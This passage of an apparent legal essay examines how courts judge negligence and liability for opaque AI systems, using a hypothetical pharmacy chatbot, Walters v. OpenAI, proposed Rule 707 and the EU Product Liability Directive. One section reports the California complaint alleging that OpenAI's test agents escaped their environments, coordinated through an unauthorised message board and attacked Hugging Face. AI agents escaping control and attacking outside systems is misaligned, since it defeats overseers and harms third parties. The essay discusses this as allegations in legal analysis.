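Precautions that a company takes after an injury are less useful to the claimant. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the customer can't prove negligence by showing that the pharmacy added the missing sentence the following week. The customer can use that fact to show that the change was feasible, if the pharmacy disputes that it was. The rule keeps companies from delaying repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. The expert should therefore base the opinion on what the pharmacy could have known and done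 before the injury.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, only one side brought expert evidence about care. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was made up, and he never published it. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

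OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, gave evidence that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce ChatGPT's false statements, efforts he called "industry-leading", and described its warnings to users. Walters offered no expert to rebut him. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he used White's own report to show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT makes up facts. He also quoted Altman's remark that he trusts ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Only one sentence of the brief addresses ordinary negligence, arguing that OpenAI had not denied it and that a jury should normally decide it. At the hearing, Walters' lawyer added that a prudent man would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people.

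Goldman quotes Cason's order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason found that Walters had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. She also rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself because, she wrote, it would make the developer of a model like ChatGPT liable for every error, "no matter the care it took".

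In the passages Goldman quotes, Cason relies on White's evidence mainly to reject a more serious charge, actual malice, which Walters had to prove because he was a public figure. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that actual malice requires clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. AEI, a think tank, reads the order as also finding that OpenAI's work on reducing errors amounted to reasonable care.

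The ruling supports AI companies less than it appears to. Cason gave three independent reasons for it, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. One was that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, so he would have lost even with an excellent expert. Cason also measured OpenAI against other publishers, which gives industry custom more weight than it would have in an injury case. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard" and so will nearly always meet it.

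A better-prepared claimant could have called an expert to name a missing procedure, such as having ChatGPT check a court database before naming somebody as a defendant. The expert could have measured how many false accusations this would prevent and found out whether any developer was doing it in May 2023. Cason used White's evidence to assess OpenAI's efforts and warnings, so neither side needed to explain why the model had invented an embezzlement.

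### The Hand formula

Judge Hand, who had decided the case of the tugs without radios, later gave the best-known account of how much care is enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

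B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. If the probability is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, the comparison becomes:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a year about missed doses. The injured customer's message produced dangerous advice in 12 percent of reruns, but that is the wrong figure to use here. When the pharmacy wrote its instructions, it had to consider everyone who might ask, and most people would phrase the question more clearly. Say that dangerous replies make up 4 in 1,000 across all these questions, and 1 in 1,000 with the sentence that refers people to a pharmacist. The sentence then prevents 30 dangerous replies a year. If one in 20 such replies leads to an injury, and the average loss is $40,000, the expected saving is:

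30 × 1/20 × $40,000 = $60,000 a year

Adding the sentence costs nothing, but pharmacists must then answer the questions, which costs about $20,000 a year at two minutes each and $60 an hour. On these figures, leaving out the sentence was negligent. Adding it would be worth the cost as long as it prevented at least 10 dangerous replies a year, or 1 in every 1,000.

Opacity mainly affects P, the probability of harm. The pharmacy's payroll gives a good estimate of B, the burden of taking the precaution, and doctors and economists can estimate L, the size of the loss, much as they would in any injury case. But nobody can work out from a model's weights how often it will give dangerous advice, or how much a new sentence will help. An expert has to ask the model questions and count the dangerous answers, whereas a structural engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load that nobody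 has tried.

Counting works well for common questions, and the sums show how much testing is enough. If the true rate is 4 in 1,000, someone who tries 100 questions has only a 33 percent chance of seeing even one dangerous reply:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 33 percent

With 1,000 questions, the chance of finding the problem is 98 percent. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each reply would need about 17 hours, at a cost of roughly $1,000. An expert could therefore tell the jury that the pharmacy's 100 trial questions would probably have missed the problem, and that a test ten times as large would almost certainly have found it at little cost. This is an opinion about the pharmacy's care, and the other side can check the arithmetic behind it.

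The estimate of P is much less reliable for inputs unlike those tested, and for failures too rare to appear in any practical test. When the possible loss is very large, even a tiny probability matters, and the formula may give no clear result. Jurors seldom do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. The formula mostly helps an expert organise an opinion and admit which number is a guess.

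### Foreseeing a kind of failure

A defendant may reply that nobody could have predicted the output. The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this idea in 2004, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a learning machine may act in ways its maker cannot foresee or control. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what they do. Krook applies the idea to crimes by AI agents, but does not accept that the gap is inevitable and proposes new offences to close it.

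Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. They discuss lawyers who have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot invented. They call such fabrication a "foreseeable engineering risk" and support this with a small mathematical model of how a chatbot drafts a brief.

Their model has a single attention head and four kinds of content, each represented by a list of numbers. Neutral facts are (0.4, −0.3), correct legal analysis is (0.8, 0), a difficult legal question is (−0.2, −0.2) and a falsehood is (0.9, 0.5). A third number is always zero. At each step, the model averages everything written so far, giving more weight to content that resembles the latest item, and then adds whichever kind of content best matches the average. If the average is (N₁, N₂), a falsehood beats correct analysis when:

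0.1 × N₁ + 0.5 × N₂ > 0

The prompt contains two factual items and two questions, all of which make N₂ negative and delay the falsehood. The model first repeats the facts twice and then produces correct analysis. Each correct item adds to N₁, and after six of them N₁ outweighs the effect of the prompt and the model invents a case. A lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would have found no errors.

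The example is clever, but it is weak evidence about real chatbots because Restrepo and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and describe the model as an intentional simplification. They blame the difficult question for destabilising the model, yet with their own numbers, deleting the two question items from the prompt makes the falsehood arrive sooner, after two correct items instead of six. An expert could not use this model to tell a jury when the pharmacy's chatbot would go wrong.

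Restrepo and colleagues' legal conclusion doesn't depend on the model. A risk can be foreseeable even if each occurrence is unpredictable. Lawyers have been citing invented cases in filings since at least *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, bar associations have issued guidance about the problem, and developers warn their users about it. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts can punish such lawyers under existing duties.

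The two sides are mostly describing the failure at different levels of detail:

| Description of the failure | Could the pharmacy have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot tells this customer to double the next dose | No |
| The chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about missed doses | Yes, and a test could have measured how often |
| The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes | Yes, but so does every chatbot |

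In *Walters*, the plaintiff relied on the broadest description, and Cason held that this was not enough for negligence. She considered the narrowest one under actual malice and found, in a passage quoted by AEI, "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. An expert can do most with the middle description, because it is specific enough to suggest a precaution and general enough that somebody could have tested it before anyone was hurt.

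Foreseeability is harder to establish against a person who only used the system. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst considers doctors, drivers and others who rely on AI to make decisions. They may know that the system is sometimes wrong, but they can't tell when. If it was reasonable to use the system at all, it is hard to call the user careless for trusting it when it was wrong. Selbst predicts that injured people will regularly lose such cases, because errors stop being the operator's fault and become statistical certainties built into the technology. He also argues that people have a limited capacity to supervise a machine, that AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that did not previously involve software, and that its errors may harm some groups more than others.

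Courts usually adapt negligence law as they become familiar with a technology. Selbst doubts that they can do this for AI unless legislation requires the systems to be interpretable. Dickinson argues instead that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

Selbst's argument is strongest when checking the output takes as much work as doing the task unaided. A radiologist can verify an AI's reading only by reading the scan again. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so trusting an invented one is easier to call careless. The argument also has less force against the company that deploys the system. A doctor sees one recommendation at a time, but the pharmacy has thousands of logged replies. Across that many replies, errors occur regularly enough that some are statistically certain and the pharmacy can measure them.

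### The foreseeability claim in *California v. OpenAI*

California has made foreseeability central to its lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI removed, for testing, protections that it builds into its public models, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as reported in Xinhua's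 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has tested these allegations. The state is suing under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so it does not have to prove negligence, although much of the evidence would be the same. OpenAI's public response so far is a press statement in which its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

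Pusateri's second point could help either side. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may have been as careful as its competitors. But OpenAI could also have expected the problem if every laboratory had identified it before the attack. The dates of the 80 incidents matter too, since nobody in July could have learned from one that came to light in September. An expert for the state would need to show which incidents OpenAI knew about before the attack and how they resembled it.

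Here too, the parties will probably dispute how specifically to describe the risk. An agent getting out of its test environment is a familiar risk, and the reason such environments exist. Hundreds of agents organising an attack through an unauthorised message board is much more unusual, and OpenAI could argue that nobody had planned for it. An expert can explain what was known about each risk, but how similar earlier events must be to this one is a legal judgement.

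Since the attack, OpenAI has reported building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These are obvious candidates for precautions it should have taken earlier. But California has its own version of the rule on later repairs, so an expert would do better to show that such measures were available before July. METR's investigation will be of limited help because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

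### Whether it is careless to sell what nobody understands

A claimant might argue that the pharmacy was negligent just because it gave patients a system that nobody could explain. The best case for this view is that understanding how a machine works lets people say something about conditions they have not tested. Without that understanding, testers can only hope that the next question resembles the earlier ones. The pharmacy could instead have written a script for missed doses, with answers taken from each medicine's leaflet, and had a pharmacist check every line. On this argument, it added a risk for the sake of convenience by choosing an opaque system.

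On the other side, people have long used products safely without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane and his colleagues discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Cason's reasoning in *Walters* also applies. If failing to understand a language model were negligent, no developer or deployer could be careful enough, and they would be liable without fault.

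The second argument is right about language models in general, but it doesn't excuse every use of one. A company that can't explain its product has to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the product may do, so reasonable care requires more testing. Like everyone else, the pharmacy didn't know the mechanism, but it also failed to find out how often its chatbot gave dangerous advice, which a pharmacist could have done in about 17 hours.

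The argument about choice also depends on the task. For open-ended questions that no script could cover, an opaque model may be the only practical tool, and an expert could defend using it with suitable checks. Questions about missed doses are narrow and predictable, and the leaflet usually answers them, so the claimant's expert can compare the chatbot's reply with a printed script and ask what the pharmacy gained by using the model.

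## Rules that would admit, limit or replace expert explanation

The customer in the pharmacy case needs expert help at almost every step, and even a good expert can explain only part of what the chatbot did. Lawmakers could make such cases depend less on expert explanation by keeping unexplained machine output from jurors, allowing only systems that people can understand, letting people demand an explanation from whoever used the system, or letting injured people win without an explanation. The European Union has chosen to make it easier for injured people to win, and its member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the change into national law.

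### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, has studied AI since 2023. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes a gap in the present rules that the committee tried to close, as discussed below.

 

Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a judge can already use Rule 702 to test an expert who relies on an AI system. But a police officer who only "pressed the button" might testify that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a photograph. The officer offers no expert opinion, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

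The committee's proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same four requirements as an expert's opinion when the evidence is offered without an expert and would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 in the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) and invited comments until February 16, 2026.

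Few people liked the draft rule as written. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that several of the five witnesses at the first hearing, on January 15, had concerns. A second hearing two weeks later drew the most extensive opposition yet, though Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism was constructive enough to improve the rule's chances. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

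Plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers, who usually oppose each other, both objected to the proposed rule, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could include emails and data copied from a phone. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the wording would probably encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

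Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became the proposal's most influential defender. She suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would not cover emails. When critics charged that the rule would help lawyers offer AI evidence without an expert, she replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, because a rule that adds a reliability test can't make the police officer's testimony easier to admit, although some lawyers might take the rule as a suggestion to offer such testimony.

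Commenters also disagreed about whether the rule was needed. A few saw no problem yet and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI develops. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, wrote that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to define separate standards for machine opinions instead of borrowing those for human experts. The law professor Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the committee, advised against separate standards because courts would then apply different tests to the same AI evidence depending on whether an expert presented it.

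In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee also drafted a note under which, if nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown it to be reliable. That party could still show reliability by having an expert describe how the system was trained and demonstrate, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The committee would therefore accept testimony about how a system behaves when nobody can explain how it works. Its account of why some AI is inexplicable is less sound. It attributes this to the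 machine having "developed the ability to program itself", but people write the algorithm that trains a language model.

The committee decided to consult technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn rather than send the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version could take effect for more than three years. Before the autumn meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defence lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* whether the rule was necessary at all. The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which it has drafted a separate rule, according to Seikouri's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*.

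By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. So Rule 707 is stalled and has no legal force, and the rewritten version would need another round of public comment. The committee's parent body next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November.

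Rule 707 would hardly affect the main evidence in the pharmacy case, because the chatbot's advice is the event in dispute and nobody is offering it as a sound opinion about doses. But the customer might offer the chatbot's apology the next day, "I misread the leaflet", as proof of what went wrong. A person who testified about why software failed would normally need to be an expert, so under the rewritten rule the customer would ordinarily need an expert to vouch for the apology, and a careful expert would decline to do so.

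### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would deal with the same gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The rule against hearsay generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it was true. It applies only to statements by people, so nothing squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, using the hearsay framework to decide which.

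Furman's committee doubted that hearsay law would fit AI systems, because its remedy is cross-examination and they can't be cross-examined. This objection is weaker than it looks, because hearsay law already handles dead witnesses, who can't be cross-examined either, by excluding their statements unless an exception applies.

The exceptions are a bigger problem. Some depend on human psychology, such as the one for things people blurt out in shock, which courts trust because the speaker had no time to invent a story. Another admits statements by the opposing party or its agents, with no test of reliability. In the pharmacy case, the original advice would not be hearsay, because the customer offers it to show what the chatbot told them to do. The apology would be hearsay, but the customer could argue that the chatbot spoke for the pharmacy. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt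 v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares. If a US court agreed, jurors could hear an explanation that the model may have made up, so Rule 707 would handle the apology better.

### Allowing only interpretable systems

Screening evidence doesn't restrict the use of opaque systems outside court. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin propose a stricter rule for criminal justice, a presumption that any AI the government uses must be interpretable, meaning that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand it. The government would have to justify any exception.

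Their main argument is that opacity often brings no benefit. Courts have tolerated secret or complex programs on the assumption that these are more accurate, but Rudin and her colleagues produced a rival to COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, that fits in four lines:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
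- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Similarly, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A defence lawyer can check in a minute whether a court entered the right age. Anyone reading the rules can also see that the prediction depends on sex and youth, which a court may find unacceptable.

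Critics answer that interpretable systems can cost more to build, because the designers need to know the subject well and may have to search an enormous number of possible rules. Rudin also acknowledges that a company can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. The usual objection that interpretable models perform worse is weak for tables of ages and convictions, but much stronger for images, sound and language, where large neural networks do far better than short lists of rules.

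People may also fail to use the transparency they are given. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The extra detail may have distracted them.

No language model as capable as the leading commercial ones is interpretable in Garrett and Rudin's sense. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small models with most of their weights set to zero and found simpler circuits, but those models were far less capable. A rule requiring full interpretability would therefore effectively ban language models from the uses it covered.

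For a narrow task, that might be reasonable. As a compromise, the pharmacy could also use the language model only to match each customer's question to one of several answers written by a pharmacist. The model could still choose the wrong answer, for reasons nobody could fully explain, but it could not invent advice to double a dose. An expert could test how often it chose wrongly, and jurors could read every answer it could give.

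### A right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision was based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring or policing, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

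In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the Act's main duties for these high-risk uses until December 2027. Those duties include keeping logs and technical documentation, so the right to an explanation may have limited practical value before then.

The EU's data protection law already contains a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her credit. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result, and the agency cited trade secrets.

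The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

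An adequate explanation would therefore identify the personal data that mattered, describe how the system used them and say what part the AI played in the final decision. This does not require mapping the model's circuits. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of approach, in which organisations tell people what would have had to be different for them to have received a different decision.

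Language models make even that harder, because the same data can produce different answers. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 when the applicant's income is €300 a month higher. A letter stating that €300 more a month would have brought approval would be wrong. An accurate letter would give both rates and state that the applicant might have been approved on another run. The lender might prefer to send the model's own written reasons, but the experiments with planted hints show how much these can leave out. A circuit analysis would be no safer, since Mahale found that even two-way statements written for affected people often contradicted each other.

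Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected in 2017 that a right to an explanation puts the burden on individuals, who rarely have the time or expertise to use it. An applicant who fully understands the explanation for a rejection may still be unable to tell whether the system treats other people unfairly. Regulators who can inspect thousands of decisions are better placed to find out.

The right would do little for the pharmacy's customer, because Article 86 does not list pharmacy chatbots and the pharmacy made no decision about the customer. Data protection law could still help the customer get a copy of the conversation and any notes the chatbot kept about them.

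### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes it easier to win compensation without explaining how a product failed. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

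Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of model weights.

The other kind of help is a set of presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

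- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume causation. To deal with opacity, the court must presume a defect, causation or both when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant must still show that whatever the court presumes is likely. Claimants have to argue that the difficulty exists, but they do not have to prove it or explain the AI system's characteristics. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

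Consumer groups wanted the law to go further and make companies prove their products were safe. Industry groups feared that the presumptions would have much the same effect in practice, especially for complex software, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The law does not define "excessive" difficulty or "likely", which gives both sides reason to worry. Courts in different countries may set these thresholds differently until the Court of Justice rules on them.

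National governments have to turn the directive into law, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. The deadline matters to claimants because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses it, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured customer can't sue a pharmacy under the directive itself. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so the new rules probably wouldn't cover a chatbot launched in November 2026 unless somebody later modified it substantially.

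### Strict liability without a defect

A broader form of strict liability would make a company pay for harm its AI caused even if the system had no defect. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended this for operators of high-risk AI, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 to help people prove negligence claims involving AI, and dropped it in 2025. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

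One advantage is that jurors would not have to decide how much testing was reasonable for a system nobody fully understands. Another is that companies would have more reason to consider whether to offer a service at all. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law gives them too little reason to do so, because a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm its service still causes.

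The pharmacy figures used for the Hand formula illustrate Shavell's point. With the sentence that refers people to a pharmacist, the chatbot still gives 10 dangerous replies a year, and the expected loss is:

10 × 1/20 × $40,000 = $20,000

The pharmacists' time costs another $20,000. Suppose answering these questions by chatbot is worth $30,000 a year to the pharmacy and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence law, the pharmacy pays only for its pharmacists' time, so it keeps the service even though the total cost to everyone is $40,000. Under strict liability, it would pay the full $40,000 and have good reason to end the service.

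Abbott's argument for judging safer machines by negligence shows that strict liability for machines alone could keep a company from adopting a system that would reduce injuries. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous reply in 10,000 and human pharmacists give five. If dangerous replies from both lead to injury at the same rate and with the same average loss, the expected harm might be $2,000 for the chatbot and $10,000 for the pharmacists. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay the full $2,000 for the chatbot. It would expect to pay only $1,000 for the pharmacists if one in ten of their mistakes is negligent.

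It may also discourage services whose benefits go largely to other people. If a free chatbot saves many users a trip to the doctor but its developer earns little from it, having to pay for every injury could make the developer withdraw it. The judge in *Walters* had a related concern when she refused to make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. Supporters can answer that companies can buy insurance and spread the cost over all their users, whereas an injured customer may have to bear it alone. That answer works better for a pharmacy chain than for a small developer facing a rare but enormous loss.

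Strict liability also leaves causation in dispute, because a company can still deny that its AI caused the harm.

### The pharmacy claim under the directive

Suppose the pharmacy is in an EU country that has adopted the directive and launches its chatbot in 2027. The customer's task would differ from a US negligence claim in several ways:

| Issue | Negligence claim in the United States | Claim under the revised directive |
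|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The customer must prove it | Irrelevant |
| Safety of the chatbot | Evidence of what the pharmacy should have prevented | The customer must prove a defect, unless the court presumes one |
| The company's records | The customer requests them during the lawsuit | The court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible, and presume a defect if the company disobeys |
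| Causation | The pharmacy's carelessness must have led to the injury | The defect must have led to the injury, and the court may presume that it did |

The pharmacy offers the chatbot under its own name, so it would probably count as the manufacturer. The supplier could also be liable as the maker of a component if the model itself was defective.

The customer may first have to answer the objection that the chatbot supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot's reply was no different. The customer could respond that the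 newspaper worked as a newspaper should, whereas the chatbot generated the dangerous advice itself and failed at the job it was built for. The customer's argument seems stronger because the directive expressly covers AI software, but no court has settled the point.

If the claim goes ahead, the saved conversation and a doctor's report should make it plausible enough to obtain disclosure. The customer's expert could then ask for the chatbot's standing instructions, test results and a working copy. If the expert reran the customer's message 1,000 times and got dangerous advice 120 times, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was less safe than people may expect from a pharmacy. The customer could also argue that the advice was an obvious malfunction, although a fluent wrong answer is a less obvious malfunction than an exploding bottle.

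The change matters most for causation. In the negligence claim, the three links from the missing sentence to the injury had a combined probability of 48 percent. If the defect is the chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice about missed doses, the customer no longer has to show that a particular omission produced the reply:

0.80 × 0.80 = 64 percent

With the same injury and the same experts, the customer's figure is now 64 percent, which is above one half. If the court defines the defect as the missing sentence, the first link must be proved again and the figure falls back to 48 percent. Even 64 percent might not be enough everywhere, because the directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, and German judges, for example, must normally be convinced that a fact is true. The presumptions could help the customer meet that standard, since an overdose is the kind of damage that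 such a defect typically causes.

The pharmacy could still show that the customer would have doubled the dose anyway, or that another illness caused the injury. It might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though some countries may exclude this defence. That argument would be hard to sustain when a pharmacist could have found the problem in about 17 hours. If the pharmacy wanted to blame the customer's wording or the supplier's model, it would need its own expert to explain what the chatbot did.
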